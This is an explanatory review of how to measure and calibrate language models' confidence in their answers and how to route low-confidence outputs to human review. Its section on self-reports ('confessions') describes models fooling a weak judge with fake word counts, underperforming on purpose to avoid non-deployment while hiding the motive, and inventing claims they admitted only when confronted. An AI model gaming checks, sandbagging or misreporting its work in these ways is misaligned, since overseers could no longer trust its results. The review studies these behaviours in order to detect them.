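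Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, use an even simpler probe. They average the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions, then measure how far a new answer's activations lie in that direction. This detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. When they instead used the direction from "no answer" to "correct answer", the probe did worse than log-probability at picking the right option, because that direction mostly captured whether there was any answer.

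Some probes predict whether an answer will be correct before the model starts writing it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, from the hidden state at the last prompt token, whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Such a probe measures how hard the task is for the model. It can't detect errors that depend on which tokens the model later samples.

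The main doubt is whether a probe still works on new subjects. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction learned from school science questions beat log-probability by 6 to 20 percentage points on related subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. In two of three models, the directions for different types of task were almost perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.15. The paper cites Orgad and colleagues, whose trained probes also transferred between similar tasks but not between dissimilar ones. Armstrong and colleagues' figures need some caution because the paper is also listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, a title that suggests a more skeptical conclusion. For the analyst's bank, a probe trained on general knowledge would need a new test on prospectuses.

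Reasoning can also weaken a probe. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on the open model GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.64 at high reasoning effort in one test. A small neural network recovered some of the loss, reaching 0.76, but it deteriorated more than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate.

A probe may also have learned something trivial, such as length. Prompt length alone predicted success in the coding study with an AUROC of 0.657. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length beat both probes in all 20 runs. Althoubi found a similar effect when counting hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he controlled for length. Harder problems lead to longer answers,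 which contain more hedges. Any new signal should therefore have to outperform length before it is adopted.

### The methods compared on the same outputs

Figures from different studies are hard to compare because the questions differ. Poelitz and colleagues scored several confidence signals on the same set of outputs. In their task, a person sees a target pattern and describes a puzzle piece, and an AI system must find that piece among 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 made 554 placements, and 53.4% were correct.

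Poelitz and colleagues computed the raw score from the token probabilities at the point where GPT-4.1 wrote the number of the chosen piece. The model's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, and the researchers added up the probabilities for each piece and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. They also tested a version of this score corrected by temperature scaling, which is fitted on known outcomes. For a third measure, the stated belief, they separately asked the model to spread its confidence over all the pieces.

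| Signal | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Stated belief | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

The raw probabilities were extremely overconfident, but they ranked the placements about as well as the stated belief did. The stated belief's AUROC did not differ significantly from that of either of the other two signals. Poelitz and colleagues prefer the stated belief because it ranks similarly and is better calibrated. But a constant score of 0.534 for every placement would have had a Brier score of 0.534 × 0.466 = 0.249, slightly better than any of the three. On the 228 placements they later used in a study with people, where the model was right only 36.4% of the time, the stated belief's AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

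Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on larger sets of questions. The table shows AUROCs for two small open models that answered trivia questions without written reasoning. EigV, in the last row, uses the similarities between all pairs of sampled answers to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 0.597 |
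| Sequence probability, adjusted for length | 0.821 | 0.606 |
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.814 |
| EigV | 0.757 | 0.836 |

The order of the methods reverses between the two models. For Qwen3-4B, sequence probability, which takes little compute, beat both agreement methods, so generating extra samples would have produced a worse ranking of answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, sequence probability was not much better than chance, and P(True) was useless. EigV and a closely related method had the best overall rank across tasks, models and measures in the direct-answer tests, but an average rank does not reliably show which method works best for a particular model.

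The type of question matters as well. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on questions with one or several sources of uncertainty. With Gemma-3-12B, every method did worse when there were several, and semantic entropy fell from 0.804 to as low as 0.707. On multiple-choice tests, guessing also limits what any signal can achieve. Althoubi derives the limit by supposing that a model with accuracy a and a chance rate of c knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers and guesses the rest. Known answers can outrank all the wrong ones, but lucky guesses look just like unlucky ones and win only half of the comparisons. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

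K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, and the chance rate is 25%, so its AUROC limit is 0.735. Its AUROC of 0.605 for agreement looks less poor against that limit than against 1.

Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one mathematics test and applied it to four others, where it did no better on average than agreement alone (the change in AUROC was −0.0003). A combination fitted on one family of models usually still ranked another family's answers reasonably well, but its calibration could be much worse. A combination fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, another open family, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

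### What outsiders can compute

Many organizations use a model through a provider's interface and see only what the provider returns.

| Method | What the provider must return | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities for a second reply | One short call |
| Self-consistency | Text | k answers instead of one |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Text | k answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
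| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | Text and token probabilities | k answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Activations | One weighted sum, after training on labeled answers |

Access to token probabilities can differ even among a single provider's models. Poelitz and colleagues could get them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Without them, an outsider can rely only on repeated answers, the model's stated confidence and records of past performance.

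Confidence scores based only on repeated answers can perform poorly. Ou and colleagues applied seven text-only methods to DeepSeek-V3, a large model they accessed through its public interface. On trivia questions, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.58. On school mathematics, most were near 0.68, and the best, 0.81, came from a method that also asks the model to assess its answer. On programming problems, six of the seven were below 0.5. That test has only 164 problems, so the results don't prove that the scores tend to rank incorrect programs above correct ones, but they give no reason to use the scores. Comparing the text of programs may work badly because correct programs can look very different from one another.

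A model's past performance on similar questions can help estimate whether a new answer is correct. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to make this prediction. For each new question, the software finds the 20 most similar questions in a set where the model's answers have already been checked, and counts how many it answered correctly. The classifier combines this count with agreement scores from 21 responses to the new question. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

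| Test | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, best agreement method | AUROC, classifier | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.029 |
| SciQ (four options) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.040 |

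Mbacke and colleagues call the stated score P_true, which is easily confused with the token-probability method of almost the same name. Agreement between repeated answers did badly on the multiple-choice tests, perhaps because wrong answers had few options to spread across. Its best results were on short facts. The classifier was ahead on all four tests, though sometimes only slightly. It led by much more in calibration, but simply rescaling the stated score gave about the same ECE as the classifier on every test except SimpleQA.

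A version of the classifier that needs less computation used one response, its stated confidence and the record of similar questions. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.667, so most of the full classifier's improvement there had come from the repeated answers. On SciQ its AUROC was 0.894, almost the same as that of the stated confidence alone.

These results depend on having many checked answers to the same kind of question. Mbacke and colleagues used 4,326 to 10,000 questions per test and trained a separate classifier for each. The analyst's bank holds only 100 checked answers, so it would seldom contain 20 past questions that closely resemble a new one.

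## Confidence that a model states about its own answer

An organization that sees only a model's text can still ask the model for a confidence score. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ended every four-option question with an instruction to state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, in a format that software can read. They explained in the instruction that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess.

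A model writes its stated confidence score one token at a time, just as it writes the answer. The software does not calculate the score from token probabilities or compare it with the model's past results. A score of 90 means only that "90" was a likely continuation of the text. Training can still make the score informative by making the model write higher numbers after answers that are more likely to be right.

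### The 2023 comparison with other scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested several ways of asking five preference-trained models for their confidence. Some prompts asked for the answer and score together, and others asked for them in two separate replies. Prompts could ask for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the guess with the highest probability became the answer. Other prompts asked for a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted into a number using either a survey of 123 people or how often answers given with that phrase were correct on other questions.

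The table gives the ECE for GPT-4. The paper's definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

| Test | Agreement among ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| School science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

On the science questions, asking for a score with a single guess barely helped, while asking for four guesses cut the error by about three quarters. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Having the model reason in writing first did not improve calibration. Results also varied by model, and with one guess, Claude 1's stated scores were slightly worse than agreement on two of the three tests.

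Most of the commercial models did not return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from self-consistency over ten answers, which is a coarse measure. This weakens the work as evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities, a claim people often cite it for.

### Confidence in a model's own responses

More recent results on open models suggest the opposite. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six of them on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In all six, stated percentages were less well calibrated than the probabilities of the option letters. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after preference training, the ECE was 0.414 for stated percentages and 0.109 for option-letter probabilities. This may be partly because the test asked about each option separately, so the stated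 percentages for four options could add up to more than 100%, which their probabilities cannot.

The same researchers found that the score depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. A chat model reads a conversation as messages labeled as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers put an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. When the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted into numbers, the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

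The researchers tried all four options in turn, so the assistant's message often contained an answer that the model would not have chosen. Labeling an answer as the assistant's rather than the user's was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Total confidence across the four options should be 100%, but on average it was between 198% and 315% with the assistant's label, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% with the user's.

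Language models' tendency to agree with their users would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

The proposed remedy takes almost no extra work. The model's answer is copied into a user message, and the model is asked for the score there. This improved both the ECE and the Brier score. It would help the credit analyst less, though, if it lowered all the scores without changing their order.

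### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

Some large commercial models do much better. ConfidenceBench, which appeared in July 2026, has 200 questions that its developers keep private so the questions don't end up in training data. A quarter involve picturing objects as they move, a quarter need exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Fifteen models each answered every question three times.

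A tester who guesses at random and always states 25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the Brier score each tester would have had by stating its overall accuracy for every question, which is a(1 − a) for accuracy a.

| Tester | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one constant number |
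|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered more questions correctly, but its confidence scores improved on giving the same number every time by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.1 narrowly failed to beat random guessing, but its confidence scores were still informative because they beat the constant for that model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better with a constant confidence of 55.

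The human tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The difference of 0.002 between this person and the two best models is smaller than the models' variation between runs, so it doesn't show that either is better. However, the human scores improved on a constant by 0.103, more than any model's did.

The instruction may have helped the models by telling them that 25 stands for a random guess. The stronger models wrote 25 for most unknowable questions, but they answered these correctly far more often than one time in four, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. A bank that asks for a score without explaining the scale could get worse results.

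### Evidence buried among other documents

ConfidenceBench questions are short and self-contained. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on work that resembles the credit analyst's. He wrote artificial fund mandates, credit memos, committee minutes and market notices, and 41 questions about them. One question asks whether a fund may add to a position. To answer it, a model has to combine the fund's current net asset value, the size of the purchase and the concentration clause in the mandate.

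Six models, one from each of six companies, searched the files with ordinary software tools. Each had to return an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and the whole collection in the buried condition. Every model attempted every question three times in each condition. All six were less accurate in the buried condition, by 4 to 18 percentage points.

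The table covers only the answers that a model scored 90 or higher, which were the majority for every model.

| Model | Clean: mean score | Clean: share right | Buried: mean score | Buried: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5 | 82.9% | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8 | 92.9% | 93.1 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4 | 95.2% | 94.0 | 93.4% |
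| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.9 | 85.2% | 99.0 | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 97.6 | 85.6% | 97.4 | 78.2% |

GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. On clean evidence, Fable 5 was close to calibrated only in this top range. Of the 20 answers on clean evidence that it scored between 80 and 89, 65% were right. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max stayed accurate in the top range even when the evidence was buried.

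A preview version of Gemini-3.1-Pro had tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, yet here it gave its clean answers an average confidence score of 99.9 and got 15% of them wrong. The kind of error probably explains some of the difference. An unknowable question is easy to recognize, and the ConfidenceBench prompt specified the right score for it. But a model that reads an outdated mandate may find a clear answer and nothing in the text to suggest that a newer version exists.

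When the evidence was buried, the models stated a confidence of 80 or higher for 72% of their wrong answers (120 of the 167 that had a numeric score). But they gave scores that high to almost all their answers. The published counts show that 82% of the 659 answers with a score of at least 80 were right, compared with 27% of the 64 answers below 80. The models differed greatly in how often they used low scores. Qwen3.8-Max scored 47 of its 123 answers in this condition below 90, including 27 of its 32 errors. GPT-5.6-sol scored only five below 90, including four of its 26 errors.

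The grading method also affects these figures. Sánchez used software that accepted an answer if it contained the expected text or a listed variant, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the expected text was "$8.4 million". Models often give such correct answers a high confidence score, and the grading error is then counted as a confident mistake. After a provisional regrading, done largely by AI, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence score of at least 80 fell from 72% to about 50%.

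The regrading also contains errors. Sánchez reviewed 34 answers that it had changed from wrong to right and judged four of the changes too lenient. He also found two questions that contradicted their own source documents, and a third whose answer key required a detail that the question had not asked for. Accepting more answers as correct would narrow the gap for GPT-5.6-sol and could make Fable 5 look underconfident. With only 41 questions, each model's accuracy is also uncertain by seven or eight points either way. Confident errors remained common under every version of the grading, but 72% and 50% are both unreliable estimates of their frequency.

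### Internal signals and the written number

A model can contain better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compared several signals on 1,000 trivia questions that Gemma 3 4B had answered. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them, and its scores had an AUROC of only 0.554. The entropy of its first answer token reached 0.701, and a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that the directions in a model's activations that represent calibration and stated confidence are perpendicular. If so, a model can represent how likely an answer is to be right without that information affecting the confidence it states.

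Training can connect a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, but the choice of examples matters. The study drew ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target score, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. It then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that score. The author's preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of low scores, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

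A second, unplanned run used all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from practice with the format. But the trained model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time and those rated 95% were right 77% of the time, so both ratings were too extreme. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On a test of other subjects, the AUROC was only 0.616.

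### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

That weak result on other subjects raises the question of what a model learns when developers train it to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to do this for multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to make its prediction before answering. The researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. One is the probability that the model gives the correct option, which they call its accuracy on the question. The other is output consistency:

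consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Consistency and accuracy can differ sharply. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Its consistency is 0.82 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.95 if the first option is correct and 0.02 if the second is.

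Before training, the models' stated scores had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the developers had held out. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yax and colleagues read the later score from a probe attached to the modified model, not from text the model wrote.

On questions near the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of the ten models, predictions on new types of arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model often predicted success on medical questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never put its chance of success below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. Across all the test questions, the predictions followed consistency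 more closely the further a question was from the training data.

Yax and colleagues compare the first kind of prediction to that of an outside observer who has watched the model handle similar questions. The second kind is based on the model's current state, so it is available for any question but cannot distinguish a firm false belief from a firm true one. The models tested were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, training an assistant on a bank's prospectus questions could give reliable confidence scores for familiar funds. For a new kind of fund, the score would mostly reflect how firmly the assistant holds its answer, and it would miss repeated errors, just as checking agreement among samples does.

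### Rewards for honest scores and for declining to answer

Developers can also change what a model gains from stating a high score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks reinforce overconfidence because they reward guessing over declining to answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

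q − λ(1 − q)

which is positive only when q > λ / (1 + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), guessing always pays. With λ = 1, it pays when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 9, only above 90%.

A rule of this kind teaches a single threshold. The Brier score rewards an accurate number at every level, but it has a loophole as a training reward, because a model could write an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and score perfectly. Adding a point for a correct answer closes the loophole. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and c for the stated confidence, the reward is y − (c − y)², and its expected value is

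q² − (c − q)²

A scoring rule can be designed so that a model's expected score is highest when it picks the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that the answer is right. The rule needs an answer key, so it rewards honesty only on the kinds of questions that developers can grade.

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* shows how often current models guess. It consists of factual questions and uses a penalty equal to λ = 1. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that scored nearly all its data-room answers above 90.

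In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

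The model with the lowest rate is therefore not necessarily the most useful. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, probably because it declined most of what it did not know. The rate also does not show how many questions a model declined but would have answered correctly. For the analyst's bank, the number of wrong answers per hundred questions and the number of refusals would be more useful than the rate alone.

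### Reports of shortcuts

A model can also report on how it produced an answer, for example that it ignored an instruction or skipped a document. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such a report on request, after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a shortcut.

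In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording makes this a share of all cases, not only those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of all cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might favor honest reports even if a model can fool the judge. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50% of the time. Training will then favor the trick. When the model reports on what it did, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time, but an admission that points to the trick is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts the admission more than 50% of the time, training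 will favor it.

In one experiment that fits this argument, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weak judge checked the result. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. Although the same weak judge scored the model's reports, by the end of training those reports disclosed nearly all such failures.

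The argument is weaker when the model does not recognize its mistake. OpenAI found that almost all the missing admissions came from genuine confusion, for example over an ambiguous instruction. If the analyst's assistant never noticed that a supplement had changed the fund's limit, it would have nothing to admit. The reports also follow a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly answer only the questions that someone thought to ask.

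The results are more worrying when the model has an incentive to underperform. In one test, the instructions state that the developers will not deploy a model that scores above 50%. After training on confessions, the model became less likely to disclose fully that it had underperformed on purpose. In most of these cases it reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But a supervisor would learn only of the errors, and the motive matters more for deciding whether to trust the model's other results.

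An admission can also come too late to be useful. Sánchez describes a case in which Fable 5, while helping him with his paper, combined correct tables with invented claims about the study's design. The model wrote "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine" only after he had checked the files, discovered the problem himself and confronted it.

A model's silence about a shortcut is stronger evidence that it didn't take one if it usually reports that kind of shortcut. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst's assistant skips a required document in 10% of its memos. It reports this 80% of the time, and it wrongly reports a skipped document in 5% of the other memos. A report then raises the probability of a skipped document from 10% to 64%, and silence lowers it to 2.3%. If the assistant has some reason to hide the shortcut and reports it only 20% of the time, silence lowers the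 probability only to 8.6%, and the analyst has almost as much reason to check the documents as before.

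## Using confidence to decide which outputs a person reviews

The analyst's bank can't reread every answer, so it needs a rule for deciding from the confidence score whether to use an answer as it stands or send it to a person. The bank first has to correct its scores against a sample of checked answers, then choose a threshold based on what errors and reviews cost.

### Correcting a score with checked answers

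Recalibration replaces each raw score with a corrected one, based on outputs that someone has already checked. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed the best-known method, temperature scaling, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They had found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a five-layer one but much more overconfident. They suggest that even after a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence.

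A classifier computes a number called a logit, z_k, for each possible answer k and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the conversion:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. To find T, developers need labeled examples that they did not use in training and that resemble the inputs the system will receive. They choose the T that minimizes

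L(T) = −Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ)

where qᵢ(yᵢ) is the corrected probability of the right answer to example i. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes this as a convex problem, which standard software can solve reliably.

Stated confidence comes without logits, but its log-odds can take their place. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses

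ĉ = σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a probability. For the bank's 100 answers scored 0.90, of which 72 were right, T = 2.33 gives the correct 0.72. The same T would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.88 and one of 0.60 to 0.54, but 100 answers with the same score can't show whether those corrections are right.

A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so this formula can't turn 0.90 into 0.36, even if only 36% of such answers are right. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another:

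ĉ = σ(a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for image tasks and a version of Platt scaling for language tasks, including programming, where the result is pass or fail.

A more flexible correction needs more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on Laya, a typed decision model, by fitting a separate correction for each group of questions. Temperature scaling brought the average ECE to 0.089 with ten labeled items per group, and to only 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling did better from 40 items per group and reached 0.046 with 320. In a group with only 25 items, the fitted temperature varied by 29% depending on which items were used. The bank's 100 checked answers could therefore be enough to correct confidence scores for one kind of question, but not for ten.

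Recalibration changes what a score means but usually not the order of the answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the fitted value of *a* was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the order stayed the same and a threshold could separate only the groups of answers it could have separated before. *SupportCal* (2026), which proposes recalibration without labels, points out that temperature scaling also never changes which answer the model picks.

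With three or more options, though, temperature scaling can change how outputs rank by confidence. At T = 2, a top probability of 0.60 falls to 0.46 if the other two are 0.20 each, while a top probability of 0.58 falls only to 0.51 if the other two are 0.41 and 0.01. This may be why temperature scaling slightly lowered the AUROC of GPT-4.1's token probabilities in the puzzle-piece experiment.

### Choosing a threshold

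Selective answering means using only the outputs whose confidence scores reach a threshold, and withholding the others or sending them to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the share of outputs accepted. It also raises the error rate among them if outputs with higher scores are more likely to be correct. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against the share accepted.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank has 1,000 answers with calibrated scores: 250 at 0.98, 250 at 0.90, 200 at 0.70, 200 at 0.50 and 100 at 0.10. Of these answers, 280 are wrong. A review costs $10 and always finds any error. The first three columns of the table trace the curve, and the last two add the cost of reviews to the cost of missed errors.

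| Scores accepted without review | Share accepted | Errors among accepted | Total cost at $50 per missed error | Total cost at $200 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.98 | 25% | 2.0% | $7,750 | $8,500 |
| 0.90 and above | 50% | 6.0% | $6,500 | $11,000 |
| 0.70 and above | 70% | 12.9% | $7,500 | $21,000 |
| 0.50 and above | 90% | 21.1% | $10,500 | $39,000 |
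| All | 100% | 28.0% | $14,000 | $56,000 |

The best threshold can also come directly from the two costs. If a missed error costs m and a review costs r, accepting an answer with probability p of being right costs (1 − p)m on average. A review is worth its price when this exceeds r, which means when

p < 1 − r/m

The threshold is 0.80 if a missed error costs $50 and 0.95 if it costs $200, which is consistent with the lowest totals in the table. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

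The formula requires calibrated scores. If the bank applied the 0.80 threshold to its raw scores, it would accept all 100 answers scored 0.90, although only 72% were right. At $50 per missed error, accepting each answer would cost $14 on average, more than the $10 cost of a review. If the bank instead reviews a fixed 300 answers in every thousand, only the ranking of the scores matters. The 300 lowest-scored answers include 190 of the 280 errors.

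Reviewers also miss some errors. If they find only a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − r/(dm). With d = 0.5 and $200 per missed error, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90, because each review prevents less harm.

### A guarantee for the average case

Conformal prediction takes a target error rate and returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

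Suppose the bank has 99 questions with known answers and accepts a 10% error rate. For each question, software computes a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and a target error rate α, it takes the score at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. For a new question, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a probability of 0.60 to a limit of 10%, 0.30 to 15% and 0.10 to 20%, the set contains 10% and 15%. The bank could send every question with more than one answer in its set to a person.

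The rule assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new case's nonconformity score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old score. This holds even if the model is poor. With useless scores, the sets still contain the right answer often enough, but they are too large to help anyone. A stricter target requires more cases. A 1% error rate requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the rule takes the largest score.

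If a new case is exchangeable with the labeled ones, the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is averaged over both the choice of labeled cases and the new case. Researchers call it "coverage", but in selective answering "coverage" means the share of outputs accepted.

For the bank's particular 99 cases, the long-run figure could be somewhat above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula implies a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, they say the figure would usually fall between 88% and 92%.

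The average can also hide a group for which the sets always fail. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the 90% guarantee still holds. For the bank, group B could be a new kind of fund. Calibrating separately for each known group would fix this if each group has enough labeled cases, but no method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without further assumptions.

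For the same reason, the bank can't assume that at most 10% of its one-answer sets are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 questions produce one-answer sets, all 100 permitted errors could be among those 400, an error rate of 25%. Anyone who uses set size to decide what to review should measure the error rate of one-answer sets directly.

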